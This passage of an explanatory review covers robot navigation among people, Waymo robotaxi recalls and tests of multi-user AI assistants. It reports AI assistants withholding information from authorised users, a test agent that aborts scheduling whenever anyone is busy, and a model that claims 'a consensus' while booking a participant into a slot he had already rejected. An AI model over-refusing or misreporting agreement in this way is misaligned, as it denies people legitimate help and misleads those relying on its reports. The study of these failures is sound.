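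Poddar and colleagues suggest that even the best forecasts were not good enough. Their errors were often close to 1 m, which is large for a room less than 4 m wide. The forecasts may also have improved less than they appear to in the table. The two S-GAN versions are the same network and differ only in the number of samples. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers score only the best of many samples. If they did so here, much of the gain could come from the scoring. With a single sample, the network was more accurate than constant velocity only when people were cooperative.

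A better forecast may also have done little to improve the robot's plans. In the simulation that the laboratory setup mirrored, the planner compared ten directions and looked only one second ahead, so greater accuracy about the third or fourth second could not have helped. With only 10 or 20 trials per planner in each situation, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. People told the researchers informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with S-GAN, which measurements of distance and travel time would not have shown.

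### Two workspaces and five forecasts

Stratton and colleagues published a much larger study in January 2026. They analysed data from 80 people, 40 at the University of Michigan and 40 at a robotics laboratory in Toulouse. Two participants at a time shared a space 3.5 m square with a robot and built towers from coloured blocks at six small tables around the edge. The blocks lay on opposite sides, so the participants kept crossing each other's paths. The robot went from table to table, supposedly to monitor their progress.

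Each pair completed five trials of about three and a half minutes, in varying order. In one trial the robot didn't perceive people at all. In the other four, the same planner used a static forecast, a constant-velocity forecast, a forecast from a neural network called the Human Scene Transformer, or a forecast from CoHAN, a separate planner that works out cooperative paths for the robot and the people together. Stratton and colleagues class the last two as cooperative models.

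| Average displacement error | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Constant velocity was the most accurate at both sites. In Michigan, CoHAN's forecasts were worse than assuming that nobody would move.

The researchers measured productivity as goals reached per second, and averaged a person's figure with the robot's to get a team score. Lower forecast errors went with lower team productivity at both sites, although the researchers had expected better forecasts to raise it. Forecast errors had no significant relationship with people's ratings of discomfort or workload.

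People who move less are easier to predict and also build fewer towers, so this result doesn't mean that better forecasts slowed everyone down. The static model has no error for someone who stands at a table for the whole 4.8-second forecast, but an average error of 1.3 m for someone who walks off at 0.5 m/s. Busy participants would therefore have higher errors and higher productivity whatever the robot did. The result does show that this error is a poor guide to how well a robot will work with people.

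The cooperative models had mixed results. Teams were more productive with CoHAN than with static forecasts, but people took less direct paths around the CoHAN robot than around any other. They also found it more uncomfortable than the robots with static or constant-velocity forecasts. People moved more smoothly around the robot with the Human Scene Transformer than around those two, and it received the most positive comments. One participant thought a person might be controlling it remotely.

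### The robot that ignored people

The robot that could not perceive people reached its goals fastest, and teams working with it were more productive than teams whose robot used either cooperative model. People also moved most smoothly around it, and some said it seemed more predictable. A robot that always drives straight toward its next table is easy for people to plan around, especially at 0.3 m/s.

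The comparison favours this robot in one respect, because its own goals make up half of the team score. A robot that never gives way can therefore raise the score by leaving all the avoiding to others. Participants were also less comfortable with it than with the Human Scene Transformer. The other trials show a similar trade-off between the robot's efficiency and people's ease of movement and comfort. When the robot took longer paths, people at both sites walked faster. In Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and they reported more discomfort when it moved faster and more directly. These are correlations, but they fit the fact that a robot and a person cannot both take the shortest path through the same spot at the same time.

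### How much people give way

Stratton and colleagues measured cooperation with a version of the Responsibility metric that is negative when someone's movements make a collision more likely. In Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.18 towards people, and people averaged 0.02 towards the robot. In Michigan, the robot averaged 0.03 and people averaged −0.04. People did significantly less than the robot to avoid collisions at both sites, so a model that assumes everyone contributes equally was wrong in this workspace.

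The study has no comparison with two people avoiding each other, so its scores don't show that people treat robots worse than they treat one another. *Collision avoidance between two walkers*, a laboratory study of people crossing paths, found that even two people contribute unequally. The walker who gives way does more to avoid the collision than the one who passes first, and changes speed as well as direction. The Michigan robot's score was also very close to zero, so people there had little cooperation to return.

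People can do far more of the avoiding when a robot does none. Only the participants could avoid a collision with the robot that could not perceive anyone. In *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, Vassallo describes an earlier experiment in which walkers mostly gave way to a robot that did not react to them. When Vassallo programmed a robot to follow the same crossing rules as people, walkers treated it much as they treat one another. People seem to adjust their share of the avoiding to what they think the robot will do, so a planner cannot capture that share with a fixed number.

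People in an experiment can also cooperate because they were told to. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), ten young men walked towards a robot in a corridor 3.2 m wide and were told to react to it as they would to a bicycle on a pavement. The researchers wanted the men and the robot to avoid each other, so the study can't show whether the men would have done so without the instruction.

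### Showing people where the robot will pass

To make room for a robot, a person has to know which way it is going. Legible motion is movement that lets an observer quickly and confidently tell what a robot intends. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested it in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, using a hallway 2 m wide and the same family of small robot that Stratton and colleagues used in Michigan. Each of 45 participants walked back and forth, putting stickers on a board at each end, while the robot came the other way.

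The planner estimates what a person will conclude from the robot's movements so far:

P(g | path) = exp(−C(path, g) / λ) / Σ exp(−C(path, g′) / λ)

Here g is one possible intention, such as passing on the left, and the sum runs over all possible intentions g′. The cost C is low when the robot's path makes sense for that intention, and λ is higher for people who are paying less attention. Suppose the path so far has a cost of 1 for passing on the left and 2 for passing on the right. The person should then give "left" a probability of 73% if λ is 1, but only 55% if λ is 5. The planner rewards movements that raise the probability of the robot's true intention, and gives the most weight to the earliest ones.

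Goyal and colleagues compared five planners, all of which forecast the person's movement by assuming constant velocity. For each encounter, they calculated how long before their closest approach the robot and the person had settled on paths that would keep them a comfortable distance apart, and how much of the avoiding the robot had done.

| What the robot signalled | Settled before the closest point | Robot's share of the avoiding |
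|---|---|---|
| The side on which the two were already starting to pass | 1.63 s | 23% |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% |
| A side chosen at random beforehand | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Its destination at the end of the hallway | 0.08 s | 9% |

When the robot signalled which side it would pass on, it and the person settled how to pass each other about a second earlier, and people changed speed less abruptly. Participants rated the two planners that adapted to them as the most competent. Signalling the destination did not help, since people can already see that a robot in a hallway is going to the other end. One participant said that the robot that signalled its destination "ignored my location".

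Custom doesn't fully explain these results. The person and the robot usually passed each other on the same customary side, most often when the robot gave no signal about sides. But people moved more smoothly around the robot that picked a side at random than around the one that gave no signal, even though the random robot followed the custom in only 51% of encounters.

People did at least 77% of the avoiding with every planner, partly because they walked at about 1.1 m/s while the robot moved at 0.33 m/s. If both turn by the same small angle, the robot supplies only 0.33 / (0.33 + 1.1), or 23%, of the sideways movement that separates them. The uneven split therefore doesn't prove that a slow robot yields too little or that people are unusually generous.

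In a second study, another 45 people listened to a recording while they walked and answered questions about it on a phone. Unlike the first group, they did not rate the planners differently, but the passing side was still settled earlier when the robot signalled one. People also still changed speed less with the planner that reinforced the emerging side than with the one that signalled nothing. Distracted people can evidently use a robot's movements without forming an opinion of it. However, each participant met only one slow robot in an otherwise empty hallway, and may have felt safe enough to concentrate on the questions.

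All five planners had the same kind of forecast, so the improvement came from what the robot showed people. *I Need to Pass Through!* (Fujioka, Liu and Kanda, 2024) describes a robot for narrow aisles that goes further. The robot estimates from a person's reactions how well they have understood it, and chooses its next movements accordingly.

### Who goes first

Sometimes the problem is agreeing on who goes first. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a keyboard game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both want to cross first. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some whenever they speed up or slow down. The first to cross gains 50 points. If they collide, both lose all their remaining points, and the driver loses another 100 and the pedestrian another 150.

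In 3,456 games between 96 people, the player who started closer or faster usually went first. When neither had a head start, the car still went first more often, perhaps because a collision was worse for the pedestrian. In good games, the outcome was clear early on, with one player claiming priority and the other yielding. Whether players yielded depended more on their position in the game than on whether they were cooperative people.

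Yang and colleagues wrote these regularities into instructions for a large language model, then trained a small, fast program to copy its decisions. When this program played against people, the two players' combined score was 43% higher than in games between two people, and nearly four times as high as with a program trained to copy the same model without the instructions. The human players also scored more with it than with any other program.

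Programs trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on all of them, because the best games contained no examples of recovering from a bad start. Two copies of the same program also did badly together unless they took account of which one had the advantage. Without that, nothing determined which copy should go and which should wait, the same problem two similar walkers have in a corridor.

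The players did not know whether their partner was a person, and they could lose only points and some of their payment. The game therefore shows how people settle who goes first, but not whether they would yield the same way to a machine they could see.

### Why the two largest trials disagree

Differences in crowding probably explain part of the disagreement. With two people in a space 3.5 m square, the density was 0.16 people per square metre, about as low as in the cafeteria runs where no planner was unsafe. With three people in Poddar and colleagues' laboratory, it was 0.19. Based on Trautman's own evidence, a model of cooperation should make little difference to safety at such densities. But the tables and shared tasks made encounters in the workspace much closer than the density suggests.

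A small room is a less convincing cause. The cafeteria floor covered about 20 square metres and the workspace about 12. Goyal and colleagues' hallway was slightly smaller than the workspace, yet people there made room for the robot every time they passed it. Small rooms do make forecasting harder, though. Someone walking at 1 m/s would cover 4.8 m during the forecast, more than the width of the workspace, so people there constantly had to stop or turn.

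People's goals seem to matter more. In the hallway, the person and the robot had to get past each other, and a step to one side was enough. In the workspace, a participant and the robot often had to reach the same table. Making room then meant waiting, and people in Michigan often reached around the robot instead. It sometimes got stuck there and kept blocking the table they needed. The hallway and the Michigan workspace had similar robots moving at about the same speed, at the same university, so the difference in task is a plausible reason why people made room in one and not the other. But the two studies calculated cooperation differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

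The robot's size may affect whether people yield, but it can't explain the conflict. The Michigan robot weighed 24.5 kg and was about a third of a metre wide, while the one in Toulouse weighed 227 kg and was twice as wide. People ignored the smaller robot more. Similarly, cafeteria visitors hardly noticed an early version of Trautman's robot, a low base with a single camera arm, once there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. He gave it a frame the size of a human torso, a screen for a face and a sun hat. But the robot in Toulouse was impossible to overlook, and it still did much more of the avoiding than people did. The two sites also differed in culture and in the participants' ages, so Stratton and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of size.

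The most important difference may be how the planners used their models. In the cafeteria, the robot followed its own path in the most probable joint future. In Stratton and colleagues' controller, the forecaster received only everyone's recent movements, and the planner tested 2,000 robot paths against the same forecast. So even a cooperative model's forecast could not show which of those paths would make somebody step aside. CoHAN also supplied only the forecast, and the controller could send the robot along a different path from the one CoHAN had assumed.

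The two-site study thus tested joint forecasts in a system that repeatedly predicted people's movements and then planned the robot's. Its disappointing results count against adding a cooperative forecaster to an ordinary planner. They are much weaker evidence about planning the robot's movements and people's reactions together, which Trautman had tested.

The trials also measured different things. Trautman recorded emergency stops and travel times but did not ask the people in the cafeteria whether they minded moving aside. Stratton and colleagues measured how much work people got done and how comfortable they felt. A planner that relies on people to make room could do well in Trautman's trial and badly in Stratton's.

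## Robotaxis on city streets

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs thousands of driverless cars among strangers, whereas the trials in cafeterias and laboratories ran one slow robot at a time. Waymo's recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole US fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A fleet that large keeps encountering situations that a trial would never include. Waymo must also report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. These reports explain some of the failures, but seldom in enough detail to reconstruct what the software predicted.

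### Cars that stood still

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) mentions the episode while summarising a CNN investigation. The local news site SFist reported at the time that cars at intersections were seeking confirmation from remote staff. If that was the cause, the weak point was the remote-help procedure, and better forecasts of pedestrian movement would not have helped much.

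Requesting human help is sensible when robotaxis rarely need it, but the staff can be overwhelmed when every car needs help with the same problem at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours, and each request takes a staff member one minute. Two people can handle the resulting 100 requests an hour. If the traffic lights fail and every car requests help once every five minutes, there are 12,000 requests an hour, which would take 200 people to answer.

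Neither Maxwell nor Potter gives a cause for some other cases. City leaders in Austin said that Waymo cars obstructed the emergency response to a mass shooting in March 2026. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to deal with stalled robotaxis. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, mentions a passenger who reported being stuck for 50 minutes behind a cluster of other Waymos.

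A stalled car is weak evidence that its model of people is faulty. The car may have lost a sensor or a data connection, or it may be waiting for remote staff or another stalled car in front. At an emergency, it may have stopped correctly for a fire engine and then failed to recognize that it should clear the road. An investigator would have to rule out such causes before classifying the stall as freezing.

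Sometimes a robotaxi is right to stop. In August 2026 a driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo that the company said was yielding to a pedestrian. The driver received a citation for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*).

### Moving off to avoid blocking a bus

One of Waymo's defects involves forecasting. Drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on too early.

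Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on 10 December 2025. Its software already had features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way.

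The report does not specify what the software wrongly predicted. A forecast that the bus was about to pull out would be enough, because a car waiting in front of it would then seem to be in its way. The anti-blocking features had not caused this behaviour before the forecasts changed. An average accuracy score could easily have missed the problem, which arose only when a particular forecast combined with a particular rule.

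The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The Austin school district listed 19 incidents in a November 2025 letter, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated the cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of another vehicle's way.

The update may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place. It is still unknown whether the later violations have the same cause as the earlier ones.

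### Lanes that people had closed

On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. It says the Bay Area software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

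Either explanation could hold even if every forecast of other people's movements was correct. A planner that counts only predicted collisions may rate a closed lane as the safest part of the freeway because no traffic is using it. It will stay out only if it detects the closure and gives it enough weight against other dangers.

Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and slowed cars down when they might be in one. But the cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers cites. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

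In another incident, on 6 November, a driverless Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be removed. In such a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on slow or stop all the traffic behind them, often so that a crew can clear the road ahead. Potter describes video of the Waymo edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer swerved into the gap to close it, and the Waymo eventually returned to the stopped traffic. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

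It isn't clear from these accounts which part of the software failed. The car may not have recognised the patrol cars as police. It may have recognised them but still treated them as slow vehicles to overtake, which would be a failure to account for police authority. Or it may have detected that they were holding traffic but wrongly predicted that they would leave the gap open. Only the last would be a forecasting error, and therefore intrusion in the strict sense.

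A planner like Isele's also edges forward when merging, to find out which drivers will make room. This is reasonable when the other drivers are negotiating for space, but the officers were not, and a planner that treats an open gap as permission to enter needs some way to distinguish the two situations. The June update had improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, but that might not have covered a traffic break on an ordinary stretch of road.

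California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because of the repeated entries into construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The traffic break also contributed to the decision. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

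By 17 November Waymo had stopped freeway driving everywhere in the US. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed a recall over closed freeway lanes. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent fix and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

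### When an officer disappears from view

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over how its cars behave at intersections where a person directs traffic. The recall came after a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November.

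A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a truck assumes the order to wait still stands. The Waymo may have dropped the order when it could no longer detect the officer. If so, it needed a way to store commands, and a better forecast of where the officer would walk would not have fixed the problem.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan raises the harder case of someone other than a police officer waving a car through a red light. The car should sometimes obey, for instance when a passer-by is helping after a crash, but not always. The planner therefore has to judge who is entitled to direct the car, which none of the navigation forecasting methods above addresses.

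On 20 November a Waymo robotaxi drove through police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026). The cause is unclear. The car may have failed to detect the thin tape, since Waymo had earlier recalled cars over low-speed collisions with chains and gates (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). Or it may have detected the tape but not recognized it as a barrier.

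A car can wrongly push ahead even when no people are around. In May 2026 Waymo reported a defect, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross.

### How readily to move off

An operator can reduce blocking by making its cars more willing to move, but they will also move more often when they should have waited. In the expected-cost formula, if the penalty for intruding is 100, raising the penalty for waiting from 2 to 8 makes the planner move whenever the risk of intruding is below 8%, rather than below 2%.

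Suppose cars have stopped 1,000 times and must decide each time whether to go. These invented figures show how often going would have been right.

| Planner's estimate of the risk | Clear to go | Should wait |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 600 | 2 |
| 2% to 8% | 250 | 13 |
| Above 8% | 50 | 85 |

With the lower penalty for waiting, the cars block the road needlessly 300 times and intrude twice. With the higher one, they block it needlessly 50 times and intrude 15 times. The planner's estimates are well calibrated in both cases, so the operator's choice of penalty only trades one kind of mistake for the other. To reduce both, the cars have to get better at telling the cases in the two columns apart, for example by recognising a closed lane or remembering an officer's order.

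Authorities are pressing operators over both kinds of failure. Los Angeles officials reportedly support penalties for robotaxis that block traffic or emergency crews, according to Maxwell, and California's freeway ban penalizes operators whose cars go where they should not.

Waymo's recall reports describe adjustments for particular situations. After the school-bus incidents, the company made its cars prioritise waiting over clearing the way. After the construction-zone incidents, it made them slow down when in doubt and gave remote staff more ability to help cars that had entered a zone. Both changes favour caution, but the reports describe no general setting for assertiveness. They also give no figures for how many extra stops the changes caused, so outsiders cannot tell how much blocking Waymo accepted in exchange for fewer intrusions.

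### Incidents and crash rates

Waymo announced in September 2026 that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Rivers repeats the company's figure. If the comparison is by distance, Waymo's cars would have one serious crash over a distance in which human drivers have 20. The comparison is fair only if the cars and the human drivers were on similar roads in similar conditions, since both affect how often anybody crashes.

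Even a fair crash rate would leave out most of these incidents. The 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November involved no collisions, and neither did the 12 school-bus citations. A car that holds up an ambulance is not counted either, unless it hits something. Waymo's cars could therefore be much less likely than human drivers to crash and still be worse at staying out of closed lanes.

The incident counts are not enough for that second comparison, because they don't show how often the cars faced the same situation without an incident. Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, but most rides never pass a closed lane. Suppose that 11 cars enter closed lanes during a million rides, or about one ride in 91,000. If only 1,100 of those rides came to a closed lane, the cars failed one time in a hundred. Comparing them with human drivers would also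 require the human failure rate at closed lanes. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the recall report does not include the numbers.

The number of incidents can rise without the driving getting worse. The number of vehicles covered by Waymo's recalls grew from 3,067 in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026, a 46% increase. If each car drove as much as before and failed at the same rate, the number of incidents would rise by almost half.

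A low crash rate also doesn't explain why an individual crash happened. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and both NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating. To determine whether the car's forecast caused the crash, investigators would need to know when the car detected the child, where it predicted the child would go, and whether it could still have stopped.

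## Assistants that act among many people

An assistant that books meetings, edits shared documents or posts in a group chat shares time, text and attention with people, much as robots and cars share floors and roads with them. By analogy, it freezes when it gives up or keeps asking even though people would have accepted a workable plan. It pushes in when it takes somebody's time, changes their text or speaks for them because it wrongly predicted that they wouldn't object.

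Direct evidence on whether the analogy holds comes from cooperative games, a household robot that asks for help, and recent tests of language-model assistants with several users, most of them simulated. Evidence about pedestrians can't show that it holds.

### Moving a meeting of eight people

Suppose an assistant has to move a meeting of eight people. From their past replies, it estimates that each of them accepts a given slot with a probability of 0.7. If it treats them as independent, the probability that all eight accept is:

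0.7⁸ = 0.058

That is about 6%. An assistant that proposes only slots that will probably suit everyone therefore finds nothing worth proposing.

The figure is too low if people tend to be free at the same times. Suppose half of all slots are good, and each person accepts a good slot with a probability of 0.95 and a bad one with a probability of 0.45. Each person still accepts 70% of slots, but about 33% of slots suit all eight. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test for travel-planning assistants, avoids this mistake in its simulated groups by letting some travellers inherit part of another's preferences. Generating each traveller's preferences independently would remove the tastes that real groups share.

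The figure is also too low if people adjust for one another. Suppose that conflicts really are independent, but that when only one or two of the eight people have a conflict, each of them will move it with probability 0.8 if the assistant asks.

| People with a conflict | Share of slots | Chance that everyone can then come |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 100% |
| One | 20% | 80% |
| Two | 30% | 64% |
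| Three or more | 45% | 0% |

A slot now works 41% of the time, seven times as often as the assistant calculated. The assistant could not learn this even from perfect knowledge of everybody's calendar, because most of these openings appear only when somebody asks.

*Simplicity is Enough* (2026), a paper on improving the instructions that AI agents follow, includes a meeting agent that is designed to freeze. The agent looks up everyone's calendar and aborts with a note if anybody is busy, although the paper describes it as resolving conflicts. With these eight people, it would abort 94% of the time. The agent is a test case with mock calendars, so it isn't evidence about commercial assistants. Aborting also does little harm if a person reads the note and takes over.

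An assistant can make the opposite error by learning from the company's calendar. Suppose the calendar shows 200 past moves, and everyone accepted 190 of them. The assistant predicts that people will accept 95% of whatever it books. But the organisers had first asked people about 500 slots and booked only the 200 that everyone agreed to. If the assistant books slots like those 500 without asking, somebody will object to about 300 of them. The records of merging drivers were misleading in the same way.

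The mistake may also not show up in the calendar. Declining a meeting that is already booked is harder than saying no when asked, so some people will accept and drop something that mattered to them, and the assistant will count the meeting as another success. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on assistants that choose between overlapping invitations, warns that small mistakes compound and that errors about people's preferences lead directly to badly spent time.

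### Agents that practised with their own copies

A cooking game provided early evidence that a wrong model of a partner can cause both faults. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players cook and serve onion soup in a shared kitchen. Some agents learned by self-play, practising only with copies of themselves. They scored very well with those copies but much worse with a program that imitated recorded human players.

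The researchers trained another agent by having it practise with a similar imitation of human players, then paired each of 60 people with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher overall than agents that had practised only with other agents. It was ahead in three of the five kitchens and about level in the other two.

Agents trained by self-play, which means practising with copies of themselves, both waited uselessly and pushed in when they worked with people. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top one, so when a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

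A model of people did not always help. A planner that relied on one imitation of human players got stuck in loops when its partner was a slightly different imitation. Real people learned to work around the self-play agents, for example by staying out of a corner that an agent kept using. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this adaptation is why the agents' scores differed less with people than in simulation.

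*OvercookedV2* (2025) describes people playing with agents that the 2019 team had put online, including one trained with a human model. When players left plates on several counters, the agents stood still in corners or repeatedly put down and picked up an onion. An unfamiliar arrangement of the kitchen, and not only an unfamiliar partner, could stop them from making progress.

Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if agents practised in many different kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that other researchers later confirmed this. Their own method also varies the partners. They trained a group of self-play agents in thousands of generated kitchens and kept early, clumsy versions as well as finished ones. A new agent then practised with the whole group. It also learned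 to predict how the kitchen would look after its next action, which requires anticipating the partner's move.

In a test with 73 people playing *Overcooked*, the new agent scored higher than five others, even though four of those had trained in the test kitchens and it had not. People rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never practised with a person or an imitation of one, so training with varied partners can partly make up for the lack of an accurate human model. But the result may not carry over to colleagues, who often want different things, because players in the game share a score.

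### One assistant, several users

Language-model assistants mostly learn from conversations with one user at a time. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models with groups of simulated colleagues who had different authority, permissions and calendars.

Scheduling a meeting was the hardest task. The assistant had to find a time that suited every required participant, and in half of the 216 scenarios people revealed some constraints only when asked. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of scenarios overall, with 85.2% success when people gave their availability at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask. Across models, success fell as groups grew from two to 20 people.

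The researchers then had a single organiser answer on everyone's behalf, using the same calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models tested this way, so much of the difficulty was in keeping track of separate people rather than in finding a slot. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trace a related weakness to assistants' memory systems, which were built for one user and lose much of the structure of a group conversation.

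The success rate combines freezing and intrusion, since an assistant fails if it never settles on a time or if it books a time somebody has objected to. In one example, a participant called Rupert could attend on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00 because of critical system maintenance. The model Llama-3-70B output "a consensus" on 10:30 and booked him for that time. Rupert had already said no to it, so a better forecast of his behaviour would not have helped.

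Refusing legitimate requests may be another form of freezing. In a test in which only some users could see confidential information, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% for keeping it from unauthorised users but only 60.4% for giving it to authorised ones. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1% and 92.9%, so a model can protect information without withholding it so often from authorised users.

How an assistant treats one user can also depend on who else is in the conversation. GPT-5.2 served authorised users about 60% of the time in a group and more than 99% of the time when alone with them. But it leaked information in 32% of conversations when alone with an unauthorised user, and never in the group.

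A model told to be careful may stop pushing in but give way too much. In the crossing game that Yang and colleagues used to study who goes first, five language models chose a player's next moves at 6,924 moments from recorded games. Given a plain description of the task, three of the five raised the estimated risk of a collision without going first more often than people did. Telling the models to put safety ahead of going first reduced collisions but made them give way too much. Asking them to work out the other player's intention first did not solve the problem, but explaining how people settle priority gave a better balance. The recorded players could not react to the models' moves, so these results are estimates from a network trained on human games.

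Cheng and colleagues test assistants in a simulated group chat, where they must find out what each traveller wants and ask for compromises. Every model produced a valid itinerary in fewer than 12% of tasks. A valid itinerary must pass nine practical checks on matters such as transport, lodging and cost, so this result measures the ability to plan trips more than the ability to handle groups.

Their fairness score, which divides the lowest traveller's satisfaction by the highest, is more relevant here. If five travellers score 10 and one scores 2, the average is 8.7, but fairness is only 20%. *CalBench* (2026) similarly scores scheduling agents on how much they disrupt people's calendars, compared with the best solution someone could find if they saw every calendar. Like the Responsibility measure in robot navigation, these scores can show when a plan succeeds by making someone else adjust.

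### Simulated users who cooperate too readily

Language models play the users in most of these tests. To test how well they imitate people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people do 165 customer-service tasks with the same assistant that 31 simulated users had faced (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

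The simulated users gave more details at once than people did and pushed back less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, it was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Such simulated users make tests of assistants too easy, much as simulated pedestrians who step aside for any robot make navigation tests too easy.

Simulated users can be more demanding without being more realistic. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate users, and GPT-4o's score as the assistant in coding and maths conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Zhou and colleagues also found lower success with four specialised simulators than with people, but they attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions.

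Simulations can underestimate an assistant too. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks the assistant had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. On tasks it had completed in three of five attempts, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Chance may explain part of the result for the hardest tasks, since an assistant can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes.

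The assistant also succeeded more often with US participants who spoke Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), whose results the simulation predicted less accurately. A team that tested only with simulated users could miss that its assistant works worse for some people in a group.

Both studies involved one user at a time, so they don't show how far simulated groups differ from real ones. Yang, Zhu and others found that meeting success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played the simulated colleagues. An assistant's score therefore depends heavily on how those colleagues negotiate. Zhou and others recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

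### A robot that asks for help

An assistant can often ask people what they will accept instead of predicting it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, tested this with MICoBot, a household robot that divides tasks such as packing a gift box between itself and a person. For each step, its planner compares two costs:

robot does the step: T_R

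person does the step: α · T_H / p

T_R is the time the robot is likely to need, including time lost to failures, and T_H is the time the person would need. The number α sets how much more a person's time counts than the robot's, and was 10 in the trials with people. The number p is the estimated probability that the person will agree to help.

Suppose a step would take the robot 120 seconds and a person 8 seconds. If p is 0.8, using the person's help counts as 10 × 8 / 0.8, or 100 seconds, which is less than 120, so the robot asks. If p is 0.5, it counts as 160 seconds, and the robot does the step itself.

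A language model estimates p from the conversation so far. In one trial, the estimate fell to 0.05 after the person refused twice. After the robot explained that it could not use scissors, the person accepted its next two requests and the estimate rose to 0.8. The person may have refused earlier only because they thought the robot could do the task without help. Remarks such as "thank you" also raised the estimate, although being polite doesn't necessarily mean that someone is willing to help.

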